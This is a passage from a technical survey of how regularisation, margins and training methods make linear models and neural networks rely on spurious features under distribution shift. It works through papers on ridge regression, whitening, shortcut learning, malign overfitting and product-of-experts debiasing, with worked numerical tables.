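where v₁ and v₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ. This can be demanding. If each coordinate of x has correlation 0.9 with its partner in y, the eigenvalues are 0.1 and 1.9. With a noise variance of 0.25 against a signal variance of 1, the condition requires more than 1,000 examples per input dimension.

The conclusion can still hold with far less data. The table below applies the large-sample formulas to the same case with ten examples per input dimension. The losses measure error against the noise-free target.

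| λ | S | ID loss | OOD loss, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.146 |
| 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.032 | 0.175 |

The in-distribution loss is lowest at λ = 0.025, where λ_n is 0.027, well below the λ_n of 0.436 at which S peaks. The out-of-distribution loss is also lowest at this λ, even though S is zero without a penalty.

Bombari and Mondelli take their lower bound to mean that a larger S hurts OOD performance. A larger S does raise the bound, but the loss itself can fall, as it does between the first two rows. Without a penalty, the errors in the fitted weights average to zero over the label noise, so they do not produce a consistent S. But they are large along the difference between x and y, because this difference varies little in training and the data contain little information about its weight. These errors add more to the loss once x and y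 are independent, because the difference then varies much more. A light penalty reduces the loss from these errors by more than it adds through systematic reliance on y. At λ = 0.1, it adds more than it removes.

The best λ can differ between the two distributions. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that the best λ does not depend on the covariance of the shifted inputs when the signal is spread evenly over all directions. For other signals, a shift can make the best λ negative when there are more features than examples, so that the penalty enlarges weights instead of shrinking them.

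### Spurious directions with little variance

Bombari and Mondelli assume that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays away from zero. If it does not, unpenalised regression can put large weights on spurious directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this for linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. Along a principal direction with variance v, the ridge weight is

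(sample covariance with the target) / (v + λ)

when λ multiplies the squared weights and the loss is an average over examples. Even if a direction is unrelated to the target, chance gives it a sample covariance of about √(v/n) for a target with variance 1. Without a penalty its weight is then about 1/√(nv), which grows without limit as v shrinks.

Suppose n is 10,000 and the direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 in training. Its unpenalised weight is typically about 1, which adds 0.0001 to the mean squared output under P. If the direction's standard deviation rises to 1 under Q, the same weight adds about 1 to the squared error. A penalty of λ = 0.01 cuts the weight to about 0.01 and the added error to about 0.0001.

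Emneby and colleagues tested probes for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's activation along a probe's direction with another person's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years better than the ridge probe, with a squared error of 0.067 against 0.251, although they measured both on the 8,000 prompts used for fitting. Replacing the activation along the unpenalised probe's direction left the prediction error at 13.7, the same as with no replacement. Using the ridge probe that worked best reduced the error to 7.1. Too strong a penalty made the interventions less effective.

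Ridge increases reliance on a spurious feature that shares a high-variance direction with the reliable one, and decreases reliance on low-variance directions that fit by chance. Whitening the whole input removes both effects. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, observe that a ridge penalty λ on the original weights becomes a penalty of λ/v on each squared weight in whitened coordinates, where v is the variance along that direction, so high-variance directions are penalized least. Applying the ridge penalty after whitening penalizes every direction equally, which they found made logistic classifiers more robust to spurious correlations in simulations and on standard benchmarks.

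With squared loss, whitening turns the penalty into λ times the mean squared output, so training returns the unpenalised weights divided by 1 + λ. In the two-feature example at λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.909 and 0, and the loss is 0.008 under both P and Q. But because every weight is divided by the same number, any errors unpenalised regression made in their relative sizes remain, including errors on low-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

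### Penalties that arise without being set

Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer neural networks on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks. S remained substantial even with almost no penalty, unlike in linear regression. To explain this, they studied random-feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random layer of p units and train only the weights on that layer's outputs.

When there are more units than examples, many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The prediction then depends only on the similarities between inputs, measured using the random layer's outputs. Each unit's activation function splits into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. With very many units, the linear part reproduces the ordinary similarity between two inputs. The remainder adds almost nothing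 to the similarity between different inputs, but it increases each input's similarity to itself.

In the equations for ridge regression, a penalty also adds a constant to each training input's similarity to itself. The random-feature model therefore makes nearly the same predictions on new inputs as a linear ridge regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n) · (b/a) + (2d/(ap)) · λ

where a and b measure the strength of the linear part and of the remainder. The first term is positive even at λ = 0. The remainder has the same effect here as the narrow spikes of Haas and colleagues.

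The proof requires p to grow faster than n, an odd activation function, and data without heavy tails. The new inputs may come from a different distribution, so the result also covers images with swapped backgrounds. With 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, λ̃ at λ = 0 is about 0.05 for the tanh activation, and S was clearly positive in the simulation. For an activation with a much smaller nonlinear part, λ̃ is about 0.005, and S was close to zero. Because the random layer is fixed, the result does not directly cover the two-layer networks, in which training changes both layers.

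### Shrinking a feature before fitting

A developer who can identify a spurious direction can raise its penalty by shrinking it. Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, use this to make graph classifiers more robust. They train an encoder, a network that turns a graph into a list of numbers, so that a second network cannot tell which environment (data source) the graph came from. To a first approximation, this multiplies the direction that distinguishes the environments by a factor s below 1. They then freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier with a ridge penalty.

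For any loss function, shrinking a direction by a factor s < 1 has the same effect on this classifier as raising the penalty on that direction from λ to λ/s². When λ = 0, the shrinking has no effect, because the classifier can multiply its weight by 1/s and make the same predictions.

Yao and colleagues analyse a two-feature case where the reliable feature x equals the target plus noise. Even an unpenalised regression uses y, because y helps cancel the noise. They prove that if y has a nonzero correlation with the target in training and zero correlation under Q, any reduction in s lowers the OOD loss for every finite λ > 0. The table applies their formulas with a noise variance of 0.25, a training correlation of 0.9, and unit variance for the target and the unshrunk y.

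| λ | OOD loss, y unshrunk | OOD loss, y shrunk to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Limit as λ → 0 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 0.001 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| 0.1 | 0.589 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.848 | 0.832 |

The best predictor that uses only x has a loss of 0.2. Shrinking y brings the loss close to that at λ = 0.1 but does little at λ = 10, where the penalty suppresses both features. Whitening would not help, because it would preserve the unpenalised predictor's ratio of weights, 0.51 on y to 0.43 on x.

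At λ = 0.1, shrinking y raises the ID loss from 0.110 to 0.196, so a developer who compared the two predictors on held-out training data would choose the unshrunk one, which does worse on Q. Shrinking also does harm when the direction carries the reliable signal. In an example by Yao and colleagues where the two directions coincide, shrinking to a tenth raises the loss from 0.667 to 0.864.

They also tested the encoder on GOOD-Motif, a benchmark of artificial graphs in which a small pattern determines the label and the rest of the graph changes between environments. Their encoder raised OOD accuracy over one trained only to reconstruct graphs by 3.8 percentage points with the strongest classifier penalty, and by 1.4 and 2.4 points with the two weakest, but gave no gain with an intermediate penalty. The two-feature model does not predict this pattern, because in that model the benefit disappears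 as λ approaches zero. The encoder may have shrunk the direction so much that λ/s² was still large, or changed the features in ways that a linear classifier could not undo. The results are averages over only three training runs.

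## Lower bounds on error for classifiers with a reliable and a spurious feature

With squared loss, a little weight on a spurious feature usually adds a little to the OOD loss. But a classifier that outputs only the sign of its score can give a spurious feature some weight and still label every shifted input correctly, because the label changes only when the spurious feature outweighs everything else. Proving a lower bound on its error rate therefore requires showing that the spurious feature is strong enough to change labels.

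### Three thresholds in a two-feature model

In Li's model, the label, the reliable feature x_r and the shortcut x_s each equal +1 or −1. The two features are independent given the label. The reliable feature has correlation r with the label under both the training distribution P and the shifted distribution Q. The shortcut's correlation with the label is ρ_P under P and ρ_Q under Q. A feature with correlation c agrees with the label in a fraction (1 + c)/2 of examples.

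The classifier returns the sign of w_r x_r + w_s x_s. With two positive weights, it returns the shared value when the features agree and the value of the more heavily weighted feature when they disagree. It therefore always follows one feature exactly. For logistic loss with any positive ridge penalty, Li's results give a separate condition for each of three events:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
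| The shortcut gets positive weight | ρ_P > 0 |
| The classifier follows the shortcut | ρ_P > r |
| Following the shortcut is worse than following the reliable feature | ρ_Q < r |

The first condition comes from the slope of the training loss. At w_s = 0, the slope in the direction of w_s is −ρ_P times a positive number, so a small positive weight on the shortcut lowers the loss whenever ρ_P is positive, even when r is 1 and the shortcut adds no information. In that case, Li proves that w_s stays below w_r as long as ρ_P is below 1, so the classifier makes no errors under any shift in the shortcut. The shift still reduces its average margin (the label times the score), which is w_r + ρ_Q w_s.

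To get the second condition, compare a pair of weights with the same pair swapped. The ridge penalty is the same for both, and the scores differ only on examples where the features disagree. Working through those cases, Li finds that

loss(w_r, w_s) − loss(w_s, w_r) = ((ρ_P − r)/2) · (w_r − w_s)

If ρ_P exceeds r, any classifier that gives the reliable feature more weight can lower its loss by swapping the two weights. The strength of the penalty doesn't affect which feature gets more weight. For r = 0.55 and ρ_P = 0.80, the weight on the reliable feature approaches 1.24 and the weight on the shortcut approaches 2.20 as the penalty vanishes. The reliable feature still has more than half as much weight as the shortcut, but the predicted label always follows the shortcut.

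The third condition only compares error rates, which are (1 − ρ_Q)/2 for the shortcut and (1 − r)/2 for the reliable feature. The values of r and ρ_P above are those of the earlier example from Li's model, and the table adds further shifts:

| Shortcut's correlation after the shift, ρ_Q | Error of the trained classifier | Error of the reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no shift) | 0.10 | 0.225 |
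| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.225 |

The training data and the trained classifier are the same in every row.

More data of the same kind only makes training more likely to pick the shortcut. If training picks whichever of the two features makes fewer errors on n examples, it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_P − r)²/8), which here exceeds 95% for n ≥ 384.

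Including training data from sources with different correlations can help, because ρ_P is the average of the sources' correlations, weighted by their size. If the source with correlation −0.30 supplied more than about 23% of the training data, and the source with 0.80 supplied the rest, ρ_P would fall below 0.55 and the classifier would follow the reliable feature. But the average doesn't show how much the correlation varies between sources. Two equally large sources with correlations of 1.0 and 0.6 give the same classifier as two with 0.8, even though the difference between the first two is a sign that the feature is unreliable.

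### Geometric skew

In Li's model, a classifier makes no errors when the reliable feature determines the label. Yet image classifiers often fail even though an object's shape usually determines what it is. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause in tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks, the reliable features determine the label and keep the same distribution after the shift. The spurious feature takes two values in training, is independent of the reliable features given the label, and has its own input coordinate.

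Their explanation relies on the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among classifiers with a margin of at least 1 on every training example. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on logistic loss without a penalty converges towards it. With one reliable and one spurious feature, each of size 1, both w_r + w_s and w_r − w_s must be at least 1. The smallest such weights are w_r = 1 and w_s = 0, so this classifier does not use the spurious feature.

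The result changes when some examples are harder than others. In an invented example, let the outline of an object give a signal of 0.5 in hard pictures and 3 in easy ones, always with the correct sign. Suppose the pictures with the usual background include hard ones, but the few with an unusual background are all easy. The background gives a signal of 1. The constraints are then

0.5w_r + w_s ≥ 1 and 3w_r − w_s ≥ 1

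A classifier that uses only the outline needs w_r = 2, which gives a squared size of 4. The smallest solution is w_r = 4/7 and w_s = 5/7, with a squared size of 0.84. This solution labels every training picture correctly, but it misclassifies a hard picture with an unusual background because the margin is 2/7 − 5/7 = −3/7.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. In their tasks, hard examples make up the same share of each group, but a smaller group is less likely to contain the hardest ones. On images of handwritten digits, they found that the maximum-margin weights grow with the number of training examples. Separating only the minority, the examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, therefore takes much smaller weights than separating all the data.

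Let R be the ratio of these two sizes, both computed with the reliable features alone. For a spurious feature of size 1, they prove that

1 − 2√R ≤ w_s ≤ 1/R − 1

On minority examples, the reliable features must reach a margin of 1 + w_s to offset the spurious feature, so their weights must be at least 1 + w_s times the size needed for the minority alone. The total size of the weights also can't exceed the size needed to separate all the examples without the spurious feature. Together, these constraints give the upper bound. The lower bound is positive only when R is below 1/4. In the invented example, R is 1/6, so the lower bound is 0.18 and the upper bound is 5.

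### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent may rely on a spurious feature for a very long time. The case with two features of size 1 can be solved exactly for the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which behaves much like logistic loss. Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training data and both weights start at zero. After time t of continuous gradient descent,

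w_r + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_r − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

For p = 0.9 this gives:

| Training time t | w_r | w_s | w_s / w_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never shrinks. Its influence fades only because the reliable weight keeps growing with the logarithm of the training time. Reducing the ratio of the spurious weight to the reliable weight from 0.17 to 0.08 takes a thousand times as long. Nagarajan and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this kind for all their easy tasks without geometric skew. They call the effect a statistical skew because it depends on how often each kind of example occurs.

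In this small case, w_r is always larger than w_s, so reversing the spurious feature causes no errors as long as its size stays the same. If the spurious feature were reversed and six times as large, the classifier trained for time 1,000 would fail, but the one trained for time 1,000,000 would not.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, they made two copies of every training image, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifiers separate the data, so duplication creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were less accurate than those trained on the balanced set when the size and correlation of the spurious feature changed. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

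Nagarajan and colleagues also show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. They do not claim this for deep networks. In one of their experiments, a deep network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures, most of them bluish and the rest greenish. Colour was unrelated to the label, yet accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test picture was greenish.

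### Large margins and noisy features

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found conditions under which a positive weight on the spurious feature makes a classifier worse than chance, even though a single reliable feature determines the label. A positive weight does not by itself have this effect. Their inputs contain the reliable feature with size 1, the spurious feature (the shortcut) with size B, and many noise features unrelated to the label. They use "leftover group" for the training examples on which the shortcut is wrong.

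Using only the reliable feature takes a squared weight of 1. The alternative is to use the shortcut, which needs a weight of only 1/B, and to correct the leftover group with noise. The shortcut gives each of the k leftover examples a margin of −1, so the noise has to add 2. In d dimensions, the noise vector of each example is nearly unrelated to the others and has a squared length of about d. A weighted sum of the k leftover noise vectors can therefore add 2 to all their margins with a squared size of about 4k/d. The total is roughly

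1/B² + 4k/d

With k = 10, d = 10,000 and B = 100, this is 0.004, far less than 1. The correction changes the margins of other examples by only about 0.06 in either direction. A new example where the shortcut is wrong has different noise, so the correction doesn't help and the classifier almost always gets the label wrong.

Their theorem makes this precise for a large number n of training examples. It requires the leftover group to be smaller than n/10, d to be at least of order k log n, and B to be at least of order √(d/k). With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut then contributes more to the maximum-margin score than the reliable feature does, so accuracy on new leftover examples is at most 50%. The conditions allow d to be smaller than n, so a model with fewer weights than training examples can fail this way too.

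In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 300 dimensions and B = 10, the shortcut agreed with the label on 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier labelled every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others.

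They propose giving every training example the same margin instead of only requiring a minimum margin. If there are more examples than dimensions, the only linear classifier with equal margins uses the reliable feature alone. With equal margins, the score is a fixed multiple of the label on every example, so unpenalised least squares also returns this predictor.

Puli and colleagues designed several losses that encourage equal margins. One of them, taken from earlier work, adds a penalty on the squared score to logistic loss. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature. The tasks were recognising blond hair in photographs of faces, telling waterbirds from landbirds, and detecting toxic online comments.

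| Loss | Data used to choose settings | Faces | Birds | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | With group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| With penalty on scores | With group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Logistic | Without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| With penalty on scores | Without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

These are averages over only two training runs. The networks also had more weights than training examples. In that case many classifiers have equal margins, and the theorem does not determine which one training will produce. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the remedy than for this explanation of why it works.

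### Later work on the same mechanisms

Noise is important to the argument of Puli and colleagues, and later work examined it separately. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares two versions of a similar task. When examples have no features unique to them, the model first learns the spurious feature and then has to learn the reliable one to classify the minority examples, so it generalises well. When examples do have such features, the model memorises the minority examples instead and generalises badly. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a matching pattern inside neural networks, where a small set of neurons strongly affects training accuracy on minority examples but has little effect on the majority.

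Puli and colleagues also noticed that varying the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy on the faces by more than 20 points under ordinary logistic loss. They suggested that large values keep training from maximising margins. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) followed this up with systematic experiments and found that larger learning rates increased the use of reliable features. The paper suggests this may be because margins become more uniform.

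*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies the order in which a network learns the features. It proves that, early in training, the spurious part grows faster than the reliable part if the spurious part's strength multiplied by the imbalance in the data exceeds the reliable part's strength. The first gradient step in Nagarajan and colleagues' earlier analysis has the same form. It changes the weight on a spurious feature of size B by (2p − 1)B and the weight on a reliable feature of size 1 by 1.

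*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a two-layer network that learns both layers. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear classifier can represent, while the shortcut is linear. During training, the shortcut eventually suppresses the true rule. The main theorem covers the case where the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

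### When every interpolating classifier fails

The results so far concern particular training methods. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no method can both fit the training data exactly and find the reliable feature.

An input in their model is

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise

where μ_c is the direction of the reliable, or core, feature and μ_s is the direction of the spurious one. The two directions are perpendicular, and the noise has variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious relation. Training data come from two environments, with N₁ examples at θ = 1 and N₂ examples at another value θ₂. The learner knows which environment each example came from. Let N be the total number of examples.

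The robust error of a classifier is its error rate at the worst θ between −1 and 1. For a linear classifier with weights w, the error rate at a given θ is

Φ(−(w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose that w·μ_c is positive and w·μ_s is at least as large. At θ = −1, the bracket is then zero or negative, so the error rate is at least one half. If w·μ_c is zero or negative, the error rate is at least one half at θ = 0. So whenever the spurious-to-core ratio w·μ_s / w·μ_c is at least 1, the classifier is no better than guessing for some value of θ.

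A classifier separates the data with normalised margin m if, for every training example, y(w·x)/‖w‖ exceeds m√(σ²d). The theorem applies to sample sizes N₁ and N₂ above 65, any positive m up to 1/(4√N), and any θ₂ that is not too negative. For each such choice and any target error η > 0, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three claims hold, each with probability at least 99%:

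1. A two-stage method finds a classifier with robust error below η.
2. The average of yx over all training examples separates the data with normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
3. If μ_c and μ_s point in random directions, every classifier that a learner computes from the data and that separates them with margin m has a robust error of at least one half.

Good interpolating classifiers can exist even when the third claim holds. If η is small enough, the classifier w = μ_c separates the training data and has robust error below η. But a learner given only the training data cannot distinguish it from the many other classifiers that separate the data equally well.

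### Why fitting every example brings in the spurious feature

In high dimensions, any part of w that is not a linear combination of the training examples is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to μ_c and μ_s. We can therefore ignore that part and write w as a weighted sum of the vectors yx, with a coefficient β for each example. We scale the noise so that each noise vector has length about 1, and we scale w to length 1.

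The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular and the signals are weak by comparison, so the margin on a training example comes mostly from its own coefficient. A margin of m therefore requires a coefficient of roughly m or more. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. Then S₁ is at least about N₁m, and S₂ is at most about √N₂ because w has length 1.

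The spurious-to-core ratio is approximately

(‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖²) · (S₁ + θ₂S₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

A robust classifier would need S₁ + θ₂S₂ to be close to zero. If θ₂ is 0, for instance, the first environment should contribute almost nothing. Interpolation prevents this, because each of its N₁ examples must have a positive coefficient to be on the right side. With θ₂ = 0, the ratio is at least about

(‖μ_s‖² / ‖μ_c‖²) · N₁m / (N₁m + √N₂)

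and a strong enough spurious signal pushes this above 1. The full proof bounds the sum S₁ directly and keeps track of the small terms left out here.

If N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and m = 1/120 (the largest margin the theorem covers for 900 examples), the second factor is 0.4, so the ratio reaches 1 when ‖μ_s‖² is 2.5 times ‖μ_c‖². For a margin a tenth as large, the factor is about 0.06 and ‖μ_s‖² has to be 16 times ‖μ_c‖². The theorem's exact constants are larger. It can cover very small margins only because the spurious signal can be made stronger as the margin shrinks.

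Xue and colleagues assume in their lower bound that the shortcut part fails under Q, whereas here the failure follows from the data model and the requirement to fit every training example.

### The two-stage method

The method in the first claim splits the data from each environment in half. In the first stage, it averages yx over one half of each environment, which gives two classifiers, w₁ and w₂. In the second stage, it chooses two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and returns v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. It chooses the pair with the largest total margin on the other half of the data, subject to the condition that examples with label +1 get the same average score in both environments.

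With unlimited data, the average score of these examples is w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s. This average can be equal at two different values of θ only if w·μ_s is zero, so the condition removes the spurious feature. This works because the second stage fits only two numbers and uses examples whose noise did not affect the first stage. The two environments must differ, since otherwise there is no evidence that μ_s is spurious.

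The condition amounts to v₁ + θ₂v₂ = 0. With θ₂ = 0, the method discards the classifier from the first, larger environment and keeps the one from the second, smaller environment. With θ₂ = 0.5, it subtracts half of the first environment's classifier from the second's, so examples from the first environment enter with negative coefficients. An interpolating classifier can neither discard the first environment's classifier nor subtract it.

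Wald and colleagues simulated the model with 800 examples at θ = 1, 100 at θ = 0, and a spurious signal twice as long as the reliable one, averaging results over 15 random draws. They compared their two-stage method with ordinary logistic training and five methods meant to produce classifiers that work equally well across environments. In low dimensions, those five methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ordinary training. Above about 100 dimensions, they began to interpolate, and their advantage shrank as the dimension grew. The two-stage method did not interpolate and produced robust classifiers in high dimensions.

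They also used the bird pictures, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They gave a linear classifier random features computed from a network trained earlier on other pictures. To make the rate of missed positives similar on both backgrounds, they penalized the difference. When they trained the classifier in one stage, the penalty narrowed the gap when there were few features but stopped working at around 1,000, where the classifier began to fit every training example. In a two-stage version, the penalty narrowed the gap by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. Both stages used the same pictures, so this version tests the benefit of fitting only two numbers under the penalty, separately from any benefit of fresh data.

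### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones but do not prove that. The theorem also needs a dimension of at least the order of N², which is 810,000 for 900 examples, and its signal strengths are chosen to suit the conclusion. The two signals can be of similar strength if the second environment is small enough, but even at the largest margin, that guarantee requires the first environment to be about 4,600 times the size of the second.

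Puli and colleagues also object that the theorem by Wald and colleagues doesn't explain failures where the reliable feature determines the label. In the theorem's model the reliable feature is noisy, so the spurious feature adds information in training, and even the best possible classifier for the training distribution would use it. Puli and colleagues' own theorem explains these failures, but it covers only maximum-margin training, while Wald and colleagues' theorem covers every learning method that interpolates.

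The randomness of the directions also matters, because a learner that knew μ_c in advance could return it. For this reason, Wald and colleagues exclude invariances that developers can build in, for example by training on shifted copies of an image or choosing an architecture that ignores position.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves a similar result for small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. It considers any estimator that must fit noisy training data to a given degree, and assumes only that the true function is smooth. Requiring a loose fit raises the best achievable error under such changes by at most a constant factor, but requiring a very close fit makes the error much larger than necessary, however the estimator is computed.

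### A regression model in which good predictors fit badly

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a setting where a linear predictor must fit the training data worse than a predictor that always outputs zero in order to predict well. The setting has no spurious correlation or label noise. One informative feature has variance a > 1, and each of d nuisance features has variance 1. The target is the informative feature divided by √a. All n training examples have the same informative value, √a, so every training label is 1. Their nuisance vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another, each with squared length d.

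The predictor is a combination of the training examples, which is what gradient descent from zero produces. The best combinations give every example the same coefficient. If that coefficient is 1/(an), the informative feature gets the right weight. On a new input, the nuisance features then add an average error of d/(a²n). On a training example, they add d/(an) to the prediction, because the predictor already contains that example's nuisance vector.

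Lowering the common coefficient slightly gives the smallest possible test error, d/(d + a²n), with a training error of ((a − 1)d/(d + a²n))². The interpolating predictor has to shrink the coefficient much further to fit every label exactly, and its test error is d(d + n)/(d + an)². The table uses a = 100 and d = 50,000. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1 on both training and test data.

| Training examples n | Training error of the best predictor | Its test error | Test error when interpolating |
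|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,450 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 81 | 0.091 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 | 0.0091 |

With 50 examples, the best predictor returns 10 instead of 1 on every training example, but it removes 91% of the test error. Interpolation needs 500 examples to reach a test error of 0.25, while the best predictor needs about 15. Ranade and Sahai prove that when n is well above d/a² and well below d/a, any combination of the training examples with a small test error has a large training error. If nothing is known in advance about the informative direction, other linear predictors do no better on average.

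A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate comes close to the best predictor throughout this range. A suitable negative ridge penalty reproduces the best predictor exactly. Ranade and Sahai also give a nonlinear predictor that avoids the large training error, so the limitation is specific to linear predictors.

Both results arise because a training example contains noise that also went into the predictor, so the fit on that example is weak evidence of how the predictor uses the reliable feature. But the results differ in what they rule out. The predictors of Ranade and Sahai overshoot every label in the correct direction. As classifiers, they would separate the training data with a positive margin, so they would count as interpolating under the definition of Wald and colleagues. In the model of Wald and colleagues, larger outputs can't help, because multiplying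 w by a constant leaves the spurious-to-core ratio unchanged. A robust classifier in that model must fail to separate some of the training examples.

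## Fitting the shortcut on purpose and removing it after training

Developers can train the model that makes the final predictions alongside a second model that fits the shortcut, then remove the second model before use. The final model therefore does not have to fit every training example by itself. This approach fits the shortcut part in full and discards it, instead of using a penalty to try to keep it small. The OOD loss is then the loss of the remaining part alone, so it depends on whether that part has learned the reliable relation and no longer on the failure constant C.

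### The product of experts

Clark and colleagues add the log-probabilities of a shortcut model to those of the main model during training, a method called a product of experts. They freeze the shortcut model first, so training changes only the main model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of the correct label.

With two classes, let s and m be the log-odds that the shortcut model and the main model give to the correct label. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−s − m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the two models combined give to the correct label. If the main model starts at m = 0 and the shortcut model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the slope is 0.001, so the example barely changes the main model. At a probability of 0.9 the slope is 0.1, at 0.5 it is 0.5, the same as in ordinary training, and at 0.1 it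 is 0.9.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, give the same result for any number of classes. An example has no effect when the combined probability of its label is 1, and has its ordinary effect when the shortcut model's output is uniform. The shortcut model must therefore be confident as well as correct to cancel an example's effect.

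These slopes also explain why training doesn't push the main model to copy the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the shortcut model gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Then 90% of examples push the main model towards the shortcut with a slope of 0.1, and 10% push it away with a slope of 0.9, so the two effects cancel exactly.

### The role of conditional independence

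Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Let x_s be the shortcut features, x_r the rest of the input and y the label. Then, up to factors that do not depend on y,

p(y | x_r, x_s) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(x_s | y, x_r)

If x_s and x_r are independent given the label, the last factor is p(x_s | y), which is proportional to p(y | x_s)/p(y). Hence

p(y | x_r, x_s) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(y | x_s) / p(y)

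The shortcut model supplies p(y | x_s). For the product to be correct, the main model must supply p(y | x_r), even though its input includes the shortcut. Clark and colleagues leave out p(y) because in some of their tasks the labels are equally common or the shortcut model cannot easily learn the label frequencies. In another task, they want to remove the effect of those frequencies anyway.

In a simple example with two equally common labels, a shortcut is right 90% of the time and a reliable feature is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent given the label. The shortcut contributes log-odds of ln 9 towards the label it indicates, and the reliable feature contributes ln 4. With the shortcut model fixed at ln 9, the best main model has log-odds of ln 4 towards the label the reliable feature indicates, regardless of the shortcut. This main model is right 80% of the time under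 any shift in the shortcut. An ordinarily trained classifier would follow the shortcut, as in Li's model, and be right half the time once the shortcut is random.

If the two features always agree and are each right 90% of the time, the shortcut model already supplies all the log-odds that the data support. A main model that starts at zero therefore stays there, and removing the shortcut model leaves a predictor that does no better than chance.

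This can happen even when the features are not duplicates. In the table, the accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but the errors overlap. The table shows the probability that the best main model gives to the label indicated by the reliable feature.

| Share of examples where both features are wrong | Features agree | Features disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.625 | 0.75 |
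| 8.75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the main model has a negative weight on the shortcut, which corrects for evidence that the product would otherwise count twice. In the third row, the reliable feature adds no information about the label beyond what the shortcut provides, so the main model learns nothing. This happens even though the features disagree on 12.5% of examples and the reliable feature would be right 80% of the time after the shift.

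Combining the models by adding log-probabilities also matters. In the earlier regression example, the target equals x and a spurious feature y has correlation 0.9 with it. A shortcut model fitted by squared loss returns 0.9y. If the main model then fits the residual, it learns x − 0.9y. Once the shortcut model is removed, the main model's loss is 0.81 under both P and Q, whereas ordinary unpenalised regression on both features has zero loss.

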